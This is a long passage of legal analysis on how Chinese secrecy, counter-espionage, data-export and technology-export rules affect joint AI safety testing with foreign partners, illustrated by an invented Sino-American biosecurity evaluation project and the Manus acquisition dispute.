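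Staff who hold secrets also need approval to leave the country, and the authorities must refuse if they think the trip would endanger national security or cause major losses to national interests. Staff report on their contacts when they return. After they leave the post, they enter a "declassification period", during which rules still restrict their jobs and travel. The law doesn't fix the length of this period. Their employer is supposed to compensate them for lost opportunities, and the 2015 rules forbid institutions from denying scientists awards or promotion because their results must stay secret. These protections don't help a scientist who turns down an unclassified foreign project out of caution.

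Even people without such posts receive regular reminders about secrecy. The secrecy office of the China University of Mining and Technology sends staff and students a monthly study pack that counts as two hours of training. Under the secrecy administration's rules on leaks, in force since 2018, sending a secret over the internet without approved protection counts as a leak even if nobody intercepts it.

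### Work secrets

Article 64 of the 2024 law introduced a duty to protect work secrets. These are matters that institutions produce or obtain while performing their functions, and that are not state secrets but would cause "certain adverse effects" if disclosed. The article leaves the details to separate measures. Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* says the category is not clearly defined.

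Suppose the industry ministry asks the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to it, to test ten Chinese models for dangerous biological knowledge. The academy uses public questions and finds that three models fail. Nobody classifies the results, but they came from official work, and publishing them could embarrass the companies, alarm the public or reveal which risks the ministry is considering regulating. Any of these might count as an adverse effect. A professor who helped with the tests couldn't safely send the results to an American colleague, even though the colleague could repeat the tests if the models were open-weight.

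The professor would have to ask whether a result is a work secret. The 2024 regulations tell central government departments to list the work secrets in their fields and file the lists with the secrecy administration, but don't require them to publish the lists. The regulations also set no deadline for answering questions about work secrets, although one applies to questions about possible state secrets. The best time to ask is before signing the contract with the ministry, because the contract could state which results the researchers may publish and when.

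People disagree about how much Article 64 changed. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that work secrets are an old concept aimed mainly at government staff. University rules support the claim that the concept is old, but they also show that universities apply it to themselves. In 2012, a teachers' college in Guangdong already treated work secrets as "internal matters" from its teaching, research and management, which nobody could spread without approval. A science ministry standard for research reports likewise has a "restricted" grade, below the three secret levels, for reports that contain technical know-how or sensitive information.

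The safety assessments that companies file with regulators before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public may count as work secrets. Neither the secrets law nor its regulations mention these filings. Under the 2025 classification rules, a company's trade secrets can't be state secrets. But Article 64 covers information that officials obtain as well as what they produce, so a filing could become a work secret once the regulator has it. An official at the Cyberspace Administration probably couldn't then give it to a foreign institute.

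The company seems freer to share its own copy of the assessment, because Article 64 binds state bodies and institutions that handle state secrets, and an ordinary AI company is usually neither. The company might still withhold it to protect its commercial interests or because the regulator had asked it to. A company that needs the regulator's approval for its next product has good reason to comply with such a request.

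### The Counter-Espionage Law

The Standing Committee revised the Counter-Espionage Law in April 2023, and the new version took effect that July. Before the revision, the relevant part of the definition of espionage covered state secrets and intelligence. It now also includes "other documents, data, materials and articles" related to national security and interests, even if they are not classified.

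The definition of espionage in Article 4 also covers any overseas institution, organisation or individual, not just a spy agency, that steals, spies out, buys or illegally provides such material, and anyone in China who colludes with it. This includes American nonprofits. The main safeguard is the word "illegally", which should protect a laboratory whose university approved sharing some of its results. But the article doesn't explain when providing an unclassified document is illegal.

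China Daily's English text, *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), applies "illegally" to both buying and providing. In the Chinese text, the word comes after "buy" and applies only to providing, which could make the law stricter on buyers than the English suggests. The Chinese verb for "buy" (*shoumai*) often suggests bribery, so an ordinary research grant probably doesn't count as buying. An American foundation would still be wise to pay for a piece of research and avoid any contract that pays for the delivery of data.

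Criminal law covers less than the 2023 definition, but its penalties are much harsher. Article 111 of the Criminal Law punishes anyone who steals, spies out, buys or illegally supplies state secrets or intelligence for a foreign party. The usual sentence is five to ten years, with less for minor cases and up to life for especially serious ones. In 2001, the Supreme People's Court defined intelligence as matters related to national security and interests that are not yet public or that, under the relevant rules, should not be made public. An unpublished finding about a model's ability to help make a biological weapon could fit that description.

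After a suspected leak, investigators can also ask the secrecy administration to decide whether the material was a state secret or intelligence. It has 30 days to answer, or 60 with an extension. A scientist might share an unmarked file in good faith and learn only during an investigation that the authorities consider it secret.

The state security organs handle both administrative and criminal cases, according to Zhong Lun's *Navigating China's National Security Compliance*. Hogan Lovells says that the 2023 law lets them, among other things, inspect electronic devices, copy documents, summon people and stop them from leaving China, but that other Chinese laws already contained most of these powers. A search by these organs could expose private test questions, as could a police inspection under the Overseas NGO Management Law.

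### What the known cases involve

In the best-known case involving a scientist, a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, a Chinese-born American geologist, to eight years in prison in 2010 over the sale of a database about Chinese oil wells to the American consultancy that employed him at the time. His supporters maintained that the database had been on commercial sale and that officials classified it only later. The trial was closed, so outsiders can't check this. If his supporters were right, the case shows that the absence of a secrecy mark is weak protection. However, prosecutors would probably view a commercial purchase of data about a strategic industry differently from an academic test of a public AI model.

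Most breaches of secrecy rules are less dramatic. In one case that a Party discipline office in Tianjin described in 2022, a man who maintained a city education bureau's website attended a classified meeting, then typed a highly secret speech into his own computer and posted it on the website so that he could study it more easily. He received a demerit, and his manager received a warning. The punishment was probably mild because there was no foreign contact.

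No widely reported prosecution has involved a Chinese scientist sharing AI safety tests with foreigners. This could be because the authorities tolerate such exchanges, scientists avoid anything risky, or there are few joint projects.

### Do the rules encourage silence?

Chinese officials say the rules are meant to protect less information and protect it better. An official explanation of the 2024 revision, posted on a county government's website (蒙城县政府, *新修订《中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法》自2024年5月1日起施行*, 2024), says that precise classification keeps secrets safe and timely declassification lets people use information. Institutions must now review their secrets every year instead of periodically. The secrecy administration says the law was also revised because digital technology has made secrets harder to manage (China Daily, *State secrets law revised to handle online leaks*, 2024). Global Times (2024),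 a Party-run newspaper, argues that the revised Counter-Espionage Law clarified which activities are lawful.

Critics mostly object to the wording. INDSR's *China's New Counter-Espionage Law* (2023), from a defence research institute in Taiwan, calls the phrase about other documents and data arbitrary. Jing (2024), in *China's secrets law could mean new risks linked to 'work secrets'*, reported for the US-funded Radio Free Asia that analysts expected a chilling effect on foreign investment. These predictions came two days after the vote and were about business, not science. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* is calmer, saying the changes mainly affect government agencies and companies with access to state secrets.

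The officials have a good case on formal classification. The rules specify who may classify, on what basis and for how long, and they allow discipline for classifying too much as well as too little. Their case is much weaker on the Counter-Espionage Law, since a scientist can't tell from Article 4 which unclassified data relate to national security.

The incentives also favour silence, because managers can be prosecuted for letting a secret out but risk at most a reprimand for blocking a harmless paper. Official messages reinforce this caution. On National Security Education Day in April 2026, the Chinese Academy of Surveying and Mapping reposted an article telling readers that secrecy has no "outsiders" and that it is a mistake to leave it to officials and staff who handle secrets. This evidence supports the critics' view that the rules discourage openness, but it doesn't show how many scientists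 have stayed silent because of them.

### A dangerous finding in the invented project

Suppose the Chinese laboratory in the invented project runs the 300 questions and finds that the model gives accurate, detailed help with growing a dangerous virus. Its American partner needs to know this, because anyone can download the model.

The secrecy risk starts with the virologists who write the 100 Chinese questions. Some virologists work on classified projects, or did so recently enough to still be in a declassification period. The laboratory should ask about this before it recruits them, and prefer people with no such ties. Each author could also note the published source for every question. This would help show that the question didn't come from a classified document, and would make the answers easier to check.

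There is a strong argument that officials can't classify the finding, though they might want to because it could harm public security or embarrass the country. The weights are public, and the nonprofit asks the model the same questions in California, so nobody in China can control who learns how it answers. The 2015 rules and the 2025 classification rules both exclude such information from classification. The argument would be weaker for a model that only its developer could run.

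The finding isn't a work secret either, as long as the laboratory made it for its own project and not for a ministry. If officials heard about the result and asked for a report, that report might be a work secret, although the original test data would probably keep their earlier status. The laboratory should store the two separately and keep the ministry's questions and comments out of the joint project's files.

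The Counter-Espionage Law is the hardest part to assess, because data on how much a model helps with biological weapons clearly relate to national security in the ordinary sense. The best protection is a written decision from the university, made before the laboratory sends anything, that the material contains no secrets and may be shared. Such a decision wouldn't bind the state security organs, but it would make it much harder to call the sharing illegal or to blame the lecturer personally.

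If the university isn't sure, it can use the procedure for unclear matters, which could take 20 working days. During that time, the laboratory must treat the finding as secret, so it couldn't tell the Americans why it had stopped answering their emails. A cautious dean might avoid asking, since the answer could be no. The partners should include a scheduled pause for review in their original agreement, so that several weeks of silence wouldn't reveal anything.

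The American nonprofit can meanwhile run its own 200 English questions and publish the results without using anything from the Chinese laboratory. The agreement should state that each side may test and publish independently. Otherwise, if both sides find the same thing, Chinese officials might suspect that the laboratory leaked it.

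## Rules on sending data abroad

Even after the university in the invented project decides that a finding contains no secrets, three laws govern how the laboratory sends it to California: the Cybersecurity Law of 2017, and the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, which both took effect in 2021. The State Council's regulations on network data, in force since January 2025, add detail, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, issues the working rules.

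These rules mainly restrict personal information, which is any recorded information about an identifiable person, and "important data", which regulators think could harm national security or the public interest if it leaked. Research data that contains neither can usually leave China without a regulator's permission, so a testing project mostly has to show that its files contain neither.

The legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, but mostly on matters other than sending data abroad. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), the version in force since 1 January 2026 adds an article supporting AI development, raises fines and applies more widely outside China.

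### Three routes for restricted data

An exporter of restricted data has three routes. In a security assessment, the Cyberspace Administration decides whether the data may leave China. Under a standard contract, the exporter and the foreign recipient sign the administration's template, and the exporter files it with the provincial office. For certification, a specialised body checks how the two sides protect the information. The standard contract and certification are only for personal information.

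The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Provisions on Facilitating and Regulating Cross-border Data Flow* (2024) set the current thresholds for data exports, based on how many people's information an exporter has sent abroad since the start of the calendar year.

| What leaves China | Route | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Important data, in any amount | Security assessment | The national Cyberspace Administration, after an application through its provincial office |
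| Ordinary personal information about 1 million people or more, or sensitive information about 10,000 or more | Security assessment | The same |
| Ordinary personal information about 100,000 to 1 million people, or sensitive information about fewer than 10,000 | Standard contract or certification | The provincial office receives the contract, or a certification body issues a certificate |
| Ordinary personal information about fewer than 100,000 people | None | Nobody |
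| Neither personal information nor important data | None | Nobody |

Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, need an assessment for almost any personal information they export. One English translation of the 2024 provisions omits "important data" from the list of what other exporters must submit for assessment. This looks like a mistake, because Beijing's rules for its own export list include important data.

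Sensitive information includes data on a person's health, finances, religion and movements. The rules set no minimum number of people for it, so sending one person's medical history abroad can require a standard contract, while sending 90,000 people's names and email addresses does not.

A security assessment can take 57 working days, or more than eleven weeks, and longer in complicated cases. Under the administration's 2022 measures, the provincial office has five working days to check the papers, and the national office has seven to accept the application and 45 to assess it. The national office can extend this last stage for complicated cases. Before applying, the exporter must also assess the risks itself. An approval lasts three years, up from two before 2024, according to Inside Privacy's *China Eases Restrictions on Cross-Border Data Flows*.

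In April 2025 the administration reported that, by March, officials had assessed 44 applications involving important data and refused seven, or 15.9 percent. Loeb & Loeb's *China’s CAC Answers Questions on Cross-Border Data Transfer in April and May* (2025) describes the report, which answered questions from the administration's hotline. The applications covered 509 items of important data, and officials let 325 of them, or 63.9 percent, leave the country. Many approved applicants therefore got only part of what they had asked for. The figures exclude anyone who gave up before applying, and 44 applications is a small number for the whole country, so they are a weak guide to the chances of a university with an unusual request.

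Exporting important data without an assessment can bring a fine of up to 10 million yuan under the Data Security Law. The best-known cases involve customers' personal information. In 2023 the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered a hotel group to pay a guest 20,000 yuan for unlawfully sending his details abroad. In 2025 the police penalised the Shanghai arm of the fashion house Dior for sending customers' information to France without using any of the three routes.

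### Remote access counts as export

Emailing a file from China to California is an export. The administration's guide for applicants also treats data stored on a server in China as exported if people or organisations abroad can look it up, retrieve it or download it. So an American who logs in to a Chinese laboratory's server to read raw outputs receives an export, even if she saves nothing.

A common proposal for sensitive testing is for each side to keep its data at home and let the other side view it. This doesn't avoid the export rules, which also cover viewing from abroad. It may still be good for security, because the host can see who opened which file and can close the account. In a stricter version, the Americans would send in a program, and the Chinese laboratory would run it and return only a total, so nothing else would leave China.

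If the nonprofit rents servers in California and gives the laboratory a login, as in the grant example above, the laboratory exports its Chinese questions when it uploads them. But the model generates its answers there, so the laboratory doesn't have to send them abroad.

A lecturer who flies to California with raw outputs on her laptop has probably exported them once an American colleague can open the files. It is harder to say whether data has been exported when an American visitor reads it on a screen in Beijing, because the data stays in China but the reader works for a foreign organisation. The rules probably do not cover spoken conversations, because the Data Security Law defines data as recorded information.

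Publishing a dataset online also makes it available abroad. *科学数据跨境流动治理的现状、思考与展望*, by Wang, Zhou and colleagues at the science ministry's evaluation centre, calls the cross-border movement of scientific data "active" when someone transmits the data and "passive" when foreigners obtain it because it is open. A published table of scores falls into the passive category.

AI testers have to work from the general guide, while other industries have clearer guidance. In early 2026, eight ministries issued guidelines on car data that define which activities count as a transfer, according to Mondaq's *China's 2026 Automotive Data Cross-Border Transfer Guidelines*.

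### How data become important data

The network data regulations define important data as data that could directly threaten national security, the economy, social stability or public health and safety if someone leaked, altered or misused it. The definition also refers to data about particular fields, groups or regions, or data that reaches a certain precision or scale.

The definition of important data is too broad to apply consistently, so the Data Security Law has officials draw up catalogues. A national body coordinates the work, and each region and ministry lists the important data in its own area. Institutions must check their data against the rules and report anything that seems to qualify. If the responsible department agrees, it must notify them or publish the decision.

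Under Article 2 of the 2024 provisions, an institution has to apply for a security assessment on the ground that its data is important only if a department or local authority has notified it that the data is important or published a notice saying so. Xinhua's *China issues regulations on cross-border data flows* (2024) described the rule similarly. The network data regulations, which rank higher, now include it too.

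No published national catalogue seems to cover the results of AI safety tests, so a university laboratory can treat its scores and outputs as ordinary data until it is notified otherwise. This is the most helpful rule for Chinese testers, but it has gaps. A notice needn't be public, so a ministry could send one to the university's data office and the laboratory might never see it. The rule also removes only the duty to apply for an assessment. It is no defence under the Counter-Espionage Law, which doesn't depend on a catalogue.

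An institution that reports its own data as possibly important also creates work for itself, so a laboratory head has little reason to volunteer. Holders of important data must assess their risks every year, and new measures on how to do so took effect on 20 August 2026, according to CMS's *China Releases Measures for Network Data Security Risk Assessment* (2026).

Broad data categories without details can hinder legitimate exports, as they did in the car industry. In *行稳致远*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, explain that earlier rules defined some important car data only by type, without thresholds or links to real uses. Companies therefore struggled to export data that had little to do with national security, even for good reasons. The 2026 guidelines narrowed the categories. A separate guide for financial information services, issued in June 2026, sets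 numerical thresholds for when personal information may become important data (Duan, Quan and colleagues, 2026, *从原则到细则*).

The government announced in June 2026 that it would write national standards for identifying important data in industries including manufacturing, telecommunications, cars, medicines, seeds and aviation. MLex's *China to narrow data-export restrictions with granular negative lists* (2026) doesn't list AI among the industries, so standards for AI may take longer.

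### Beijing's list and its entry on test data

Free trade zones may publish "negative lists" of data that can go abroad only by one of the three routes. Other data in the fields that a list covers can be sent abroad freely. On 11 May 2026, Beijing extended its list from the free trade zone to the whole city and to nine sectors, including AI, according to Beijing Daily's *Cross-Border Data Transfer Negative List Measures Benefit Businesses Across Beijing* (2026).

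The AI section of the Beijing government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025版）* comes closest to an official statement about model testing. Its first entry classifies "high-value sensitive data" from research and design as important data if it is tied to the industry's competitiveness. The examples are algorithm source code, key components, control programs, foundation-model data, data analysis results, and "test data" (*ceshi shuju*). A second entry covers text, images and audio whose content could harm national security or public health if it leaked.

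On its face, the first entry would require a security assessment before a company sent a foreign evaluator unpublished test results for its own model. But a note at the end of the section limits it to companies in the AI field and to training data, defined as the input samples used to train a model, which suggests that test scores aren't covered. A company lawyer who saw "test data" in the list would probably still advise asking first, so the entry may deter companies such as Moonshot AI, which is based in Beijing.

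The list restricts personal information less than the national rules do. An AI company can send abroad text containing sensitive information about up to 10,000 people for model training, algorithm development or product testing without using any route, whereas the national rules would require a contract or certification. The note on training data leaves unclear whether user conversations sent for a safety test would qualify.

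A public university in Beijing benefits less from the list. The city lets public institutions file under it, and the district and then the city each have ten working days to review a filing. But the list's AI section covers only companies, so the national rules apply to a university's test results, and Article 2 of those rules protects the university.

The same city rules have an annex that officials use to identify important data when the responsible ministry has set no standard. Its biosecurity heading mentions data about virus research or biological laboratories, and its example of important data is any biosecurity data that concerns national security or human safety. An official could put questions about growing viruses under that heading. But the rules direct the city's departments to use the annex when writing a catalogue, so the better view is that it isn't itself a notice that particular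 data is important. A laboratory that wants reassurance can ask one of the city's data service centres, which advise exporters.

### The exemption for academic cooperation

Article 3 of the 2024 provisions exempts data from all three routes if it is generated in international trade, cross-border transport, "academic cooperation", or multinational manufacturing and marketing, "provided that such data does not include personal information or important data". The English version has only "generated", but the Chinese has "collected and generated" (*shouji he chansheng*), so the exemption should also cover published questions that the partners gather for a test.

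The provisions don't define "academic cooperation." This helps a nonprofit evaluator, because Article 3 describes an activity and doesn't require a particular kind of institution to take part. The police read the academic exemption in the Overseas NGO Management Law much more narrowly. A joint study that two teams intend to publish should qualify under Article 3. A paid evaluation that a Chinese company commissions for its own use would be harder to call academic, although it might count as trade, which Article 3 also exempts.

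The exemption is largely redundant, because data that is neither personal nor important needs none of the three routes anyway. It is still useful in practice, because a lecturer can show a nervous administrator an official text under which sending such data for academic cooperation needs no approval.

A file that contains even a small amount of personal information loses the Article 3 exemption, but the exporter may still not have to make a filing. Article 5 separately exempts ordinary personal information about fewer than 100,000 people, unless the exporter runs critical infrastructure. The exporter must still tell the people concerned, get their separate consent if it relies on consent, and assess the effect on them.

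Neither exemption affects the rules on secrets or technology exports. Beijing's list explicitly leaves data involving controlled technology subject to the export-control and foreign-trade laws.

### The 2018 measures on scientific data

Chinese scientists also have older duties to their own institutions under the Measures for Managing Scientific Data, which the State Council's General Office issued in March 2018. As Wang and colleagues quote them, the Measures cover data from basic research, applied research and experimental development in natural science and engineering, as well as data from observation, surveys and testing that is used in research. This definition includes questions, model outputs and scores.

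The measures make government-funded data open by default. Institutions may not openly share data that involves state secrets, national security, the public interest, trade secrets or privacy. If they need to share such data, they must check the purpose, the user's qualifications and the confidentiality arrangements, and limit how many people have access. If a foreign journal asks authors for government-funded data, they must first submit it to their institution.

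An American foundation, however, pays for the invented project. For privately funded work, the measures require data to be submitted to the authorities only when it touches on state secrets, national security or the public interest. A finding that a public model helps people grow a virus could well touch on the last two. The laboratory might then have to deposit the data in China. That wouldn't forbid sharing it with the Americans, but it would give more people access to hazardous data.

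The 2018 measures have less legal force than the data laws, and they leave most decisions to the institution. Under the measures, a university can ask to see a dataset even when the Cyberspace Administration has no interest in it.

### Could the ban on foreign law enforcement cover CAISI?

Under Article 36 of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), nobody in China may provide data stored there to "any overseas judicial or law enforcement body" without the approval of the competent Chinese authorities. Unlike the other export rules, this ban has no threshold and no exemption for academic work, so it applies even to a single spreadsheet of scores.

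Chen (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, treats the article as a blocking statute, a law that forbids people from obeying a foreign government's legal demands. The article also binds multinational companies with operations in China (Jones Day, *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data*, 2021). A violation can bring a fine of up to 5 million yuan (Clifford Chance, *PRC Data Security Law*, 2021).

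CAISI can't prosecute or fine anyone, so it doesn't appear to be a judicial or law enforcement body. On an ordinary reading, a Chinese laboratory wouldn't break Article 36 by sending it scores.

The article could be read more widely because the Chinese term for law enforcement, *zhifa*, includes administrative agencies that inspect and penalise companies, as well as the police. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also enforces American export controls. If the department used test results in a case against a Chinese company, an official in Beijing could argue that the laboratory had indirectly supplied an enforcement body. This reading is strained, since the article covers bodies and not their parent ministries, but a university would hardly want to be the first to have it tested.

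But if the part of the department that enforces export controls directly asked the Chinese university for records showing that no military laboratory had used certain American chips, Article 36 would clearly apply, even if the answer was innocent. The university should seek approval before it replies.

Article 36 doesn't prevent the American nonprofit from answering a subpoena with data it has already received, because neither the nonprofit nor its copy is in China. The Chinese laboratory would be more exposed to the rule if it had known from the start that the nonprofit would pass everything to an enforcement agency. Their agreement could say that the nonprofit will share unpublished Chinese material with a government only when American law compels it, and will warn the laboratory first where it legally can. CAISI could still read the published paper.

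### Which route each test material needs

**Questions.** The nonprofit's 200 English questions came from abroad, and the laboratory returns them with a Chinese translation. The 100 new Chinese questions contain no personal information, except perhaps the names of the virologists who wrote them. Both sets fit the academic exemption unless they contain important data. The main reason to think they might is the biosecurity entry in Beijing's annex, so the published source that each virologist notes for secrecy purposes would help here too. A question based on unpublished laboratory experience is riskier, and the team should leave it out or ask the university before sending it.

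**Raw outputs** also need no transfer route as long as nobody has notified the university that they are important data. Officials would be most likely to reclassify this material, because a correct answer about growing a virus could harm public health if it spread. The nonprofit can run the Chinese questions on its own copy of the model with the same settings and get similar answers, so the laboratory need only send the few outputs on which the two sides disagree. If an answer names a real scientist, the file contains personal information and loses the academic exemption, but the exemption for data on fewer than 100,000 people covers it.

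The project doesn't use conversations between users and chatbots, and the partners should keep it that way. The nonprofit might want them later, since real conversations show how people try to misuse a model better than invented questions do. But only a company that runs a chatbot would have them, and they can include details of users' illnesses, debts and families. Under the national rules, sending sensitive information about even one user abroad would require a standard contract or certification, and sending it for 10,000 or more users would require a security assessment. Removing names isn't enough if someone could still identify the user. The company could instead analyse the conversations in China and share only the number of dangerous requests and how often the model complied.

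**Scores.** A table showing that the model answered 64 of 100 questions correctly contains no personal information, and the academic exemption covers it. If the partners want to compare individual graders, the laboratory can replace each name with a code and keep the key in Beijing. The coded marks still count as personal information while the key exists, but the laboratory need not file anything because there are only a few graders. It should ask the graders for consent when it recruits them.

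If the university were notified that one of these files was important data, the laboratory would have to stop sending it, and applying for approval would take at least three of the project's ten months. The lecturer couldn't avoid the delay by carrying the file to California. She could still work with the nonprofit on the English questions, using answers the nonprofit had generated on its own computers.

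## Technology-export controls and exit bans

The laboratory in the invented project may be exporting technology when it explains how it prompts the model and scores the answers. Chinese law regulates technology exports separately from data. The technology rules cover know-how, whether someone licenses it, emails it or explains it in person. Since September 2026, the government has also had express power to bar people who break these rules from leaving China.

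### Prohibited, restricted and free technology

The Foreign Trade Law, whose latest revision took effect in March 2026, is the legal basis for these controls, and the State Council's regulations on technology imports and exports contain most of the detail. The regulations define a technology export as a transfer from China to a foreign party through trade, investment, or economic and technical cooperation. This definition covers patent licences, technical secrets and technical services, and it might also cover an unpaid joint study as a form of technical cooperation.

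China's commerce and science ministries publish a catalogue of prohibited and restricted technologies. Nobody may export the prohibited ones, and exporters need a licence for the restricted ones. Technologies outside the catalogue can be exported freely, but the exporter still has to register the contract, as the commerce ministry explained in July 2025. Registration only records the deal, and the contract is valid without it.

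A licence to export restricted technology requires two rounds of review. The commerce authorities first have 30 working days to review the technology with the science authorities. If they agree to the export, they issue a letter of intent, and only then may the exporter hold substantive negotiations and sign a contract. The commerce authorities then have 15 working days to decide on the licence. Scientists usually discuss a method in detail before anyone drafts an agreement, so if the method turned out to be restricted, those discussions might already have broken the rules.

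It is unclear how often universities register unpaid research agreements, but they do know about the catalogue. Peking University's research office posted the 2020 changes on its website, presumably because it thought they could affect the university's researchers.

### The AI entries in the catalogue

The ministries first issued the catalogue in 2001 and added AI technologies to it in late August 2020. According to the Taipei Times (2020), the additions covered AI interfaces, such as speech and text recognition, and systems that analyse data to recommend content. The Trump administration was forcing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American operations at the time, and a trade expert told Xinhua that the new entries could cover ByteDance's technology.

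In December 2023, the ministries limited the interface entry to interfaces for Chinese and minority languages, following a proposal described in Akin Gump's *The Ministry of Commerce published a draft amendment* (2022). The same revision cut the catalogue from 164 items to 134, with 24 prohibited and 110 restricted, according to Xinhua's *China revises catalogue of technologies subject to export bans, restrictions* (2023). Duan, Lu and colleagues (2024) considered the changes good news for internet and AI companies with business abroad in *因时而变*, a commentary from Han Kun. The next revision, in July 2025, mostly concerned batteries and metals and did not change the AI entries.

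CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, shows what a tester would have to check. No entry mentions large language models, model weights or model testing. A few restricted entries come close to things that testers do:

- AI interface technology specialised for Chinese or for minority languages
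- "smart exam paper grading technology" for the same languages
- technology for finding software vulnerabilities, and for compiling and injecting malicious code
- technology for detecting or tracing cyberattacks

The catalogue's exam-grading entry was probably meant for schools, but a program that marks a model's written answers in Chinese does a similar job. A laboratory with such a program would have to check whether it could send the code abroad. The cyber entries are a bigger obstacle because they restrict "vulnerability discovery and mining technology" without any threshold. To test whether a model can hack, testers often build tools that help it find vulnerabilities. A joint cyber test is therefore riskier than a joint biology test, at least under the catalogue.

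### The draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the ministries proposed export controls on 40 more technologies, prohibiting 14 and restricting 26. AI accounts for 23, solar power for 12 and biomedicine for five. The Associated Press' *China Moves to Curb Tech Exports, Including AI, Citing National Security Risks* (2026) connected the proposal to China's technology race with the United States. The commerce ministry's spokesperson told Xinhua the proposal was a routine revision aimed at no particular country.

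In November, the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) explained the proposed thresholds in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*. A model's core technology would be restricted if the model took at least 10^26 computing operations to train, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or met a "globally leading" standard. Core technology includes the weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for improving training or making the model run faster. The draft would also restrict some models trained on important data, even if the data itself never left China.

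The draft would also ban the export of AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict AI-assisted vulnerability discovery that meets certain criteria.

Other parts of the proposal would help researchers. The spokesperson said the controls would not cover technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. Restricted AI technology would qualify for an automatic licence if the exporter was releasing it as open source, using foreign resources for joint research or helping to write international standards. Letting foreign customers query a restricted model through an API, which returns answers without handing over the weights, would not count as exporting the model's technology.

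These were still proposals in mid-November, but one requirement took effect on the day of the announcement. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, anyone exporting a technology on the draft list must first register with the commerce ministry. According to Jincheng Tongda & Neal, this applies to selling the technology, licensing it for use abroad (including licensing model weights), passing control of it to a foreign owner, and any other case the ministry specifies. The requirement also covers exports that had begun but weren't complete by 16 October.

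Officials have reasons for tighter control besides security. In the commentary *China's dynamic adjustments to its tech export management*, Global Times complains that American investment rules have led some US funds to make Chinese start-ups leave China. It gives the example of a video-generation company that closed its Shenzhen entity and moved its whole team and technology to the United States. It also points out that South Korea and other countries restrict exports of advanced technology. This is a fair defence of having a catalogue of restricted technologies, but it doesn't show whether China's entries are clear enough for a scientist to follow.

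### The Export Control Law

A second system, under the Export Control Law of 2020, covers military and nuclear items and "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. When the ministries announced their revision of the catalogue in July 2025, they assigned any dual-use technology to this system.

The Export Control Law applies to technical data as well as equipment, and it covers Chinese citizens who supply a controlled item to a foreigner, even inside China. Teaching a controlled technique to an American visitor in a Beijing laboratory could therefore count as an export. The commerce ministry has interpreted "technology" broadly. Its October 2025 notice on rare earths included process parameters and simulation data, and counted individual citizens as exporters. The ministry suspended the notice a month later as part of a trade truce with the United States, so it is useful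 mainly as a sign of the ministry's thinking.

The control lists don't seem to have an entry for testing AI models. But Article 12 of the Export Control Law also requires a licence for unlisted goods, technologies and services if the exporter knows, or should know, that they might endanger national security or help someone make weapons of mass destruction. This provision is the one most likely to affect biology tests, because a set of correct answers about growing a dangerous virus could help a weapon-maker, even if a safety laboratory sends it to a group that works to prevent such weapons. It should count strongly in the laboratory's favour that the recipient does this work, and that anyone can get the same answers from a public model, but neither point formally exempts the laboratory.

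### Methods, parameters and advice

Most testing methods are probably freely exportable technology. Prompt templates, scoring rules, the number of runs and the way graders settle disagreements don't match any entry in the 2025 catalogue, unless the test concerns cyberattacks or uses specialised software for the Chinese language. The partners would only have to register their agreement, and only if the authorities consider it a technology contract.

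Model weights are harder to classify. The 2025 catalogue doesn't name them, although an official could argue that the weights of a Chinese chatbot contain interface technology for Chinese. Under the draft, the weights of a large enough model would clearly be restricted. A company that wanted foreign experts to test such a model before release could avoid needing a technology licence by giving them API access. The testers could then run a set of questions, but they couldn't retrain the model to see what it can do without its safeguards.

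Giving advice can count as an export even if nobody sends a file. Song and Guan (2026), also lawyers at Han Kun, advise companies to ask whether oral communications, remote access, cloud storage or portable devices could transfer controlled technology. Tips on training a model above the draft's thresholds might match a catalogue entry, but tips on prompting an existing model rarely would, even if they also improved its performance in ordinary use.

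Publication reduces most of these problems. Repeating a method from a public paper to an American colleague transfers nothing she couldn't already get. The draft would formally exempt technology that has already entered the public domain, but this doesn't clearly protect the first publication of a restricted method. It also doesn't cover what a paper leaves out. A researcher who has published a prompting method may still know which variations failed and why, and foreign partners often want this unpublished knowledge.

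If the draft became law, the developer of an open-weight model above the threshold would need an automatic licence to release the weights. Once the weights were public, a Chinese university and an American nonprofit could each download them without either exporting the model to the other. Sharing a version that the university had retrained itself could still count as an export, because its changes wouldn't be public.

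### The Manus case

The best-known recent dispute over AI technology leaving China involved a company rather than a university. Butterfly Effect, a start-up founded in Beijing in 2022, makes the AI agent Manus. AFP's *Caught between great powers* (2026) reports that state media praised Manus when it launched in March 2025, and that the American investor Benchmark Capital led a $75 million funding round two months later. The US government then investigated Benchmark under its rules on investment in Chinese AI. In mid-2025 the start-up laid off dozens of staff in Beijing and Wuhan and moved its core team to Singapore. A source who knew the company told AFP that the American investigation was the main reason.

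Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying Manus for a reported $2 billion. In January 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would check whether the deal complied with rules on export control, technology exports and outbound investment. In March, the Financial Times reported that the authorities had barred two Manus co-founders from leaving China, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*.

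In April the state planning body announced that it would "prohibit the foreign investment" and required the parties to withdraw from the deal. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* attributes the decision to the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks, and AFP reports that the decision relied on review measures in place since 2021. The start-up's team had moved to Singapore, but Butterfly Effect was still registered in China.

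Undoing the purchase took months. By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to stop using it, while the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). On 11 August, Manus said it would soon be independent again.

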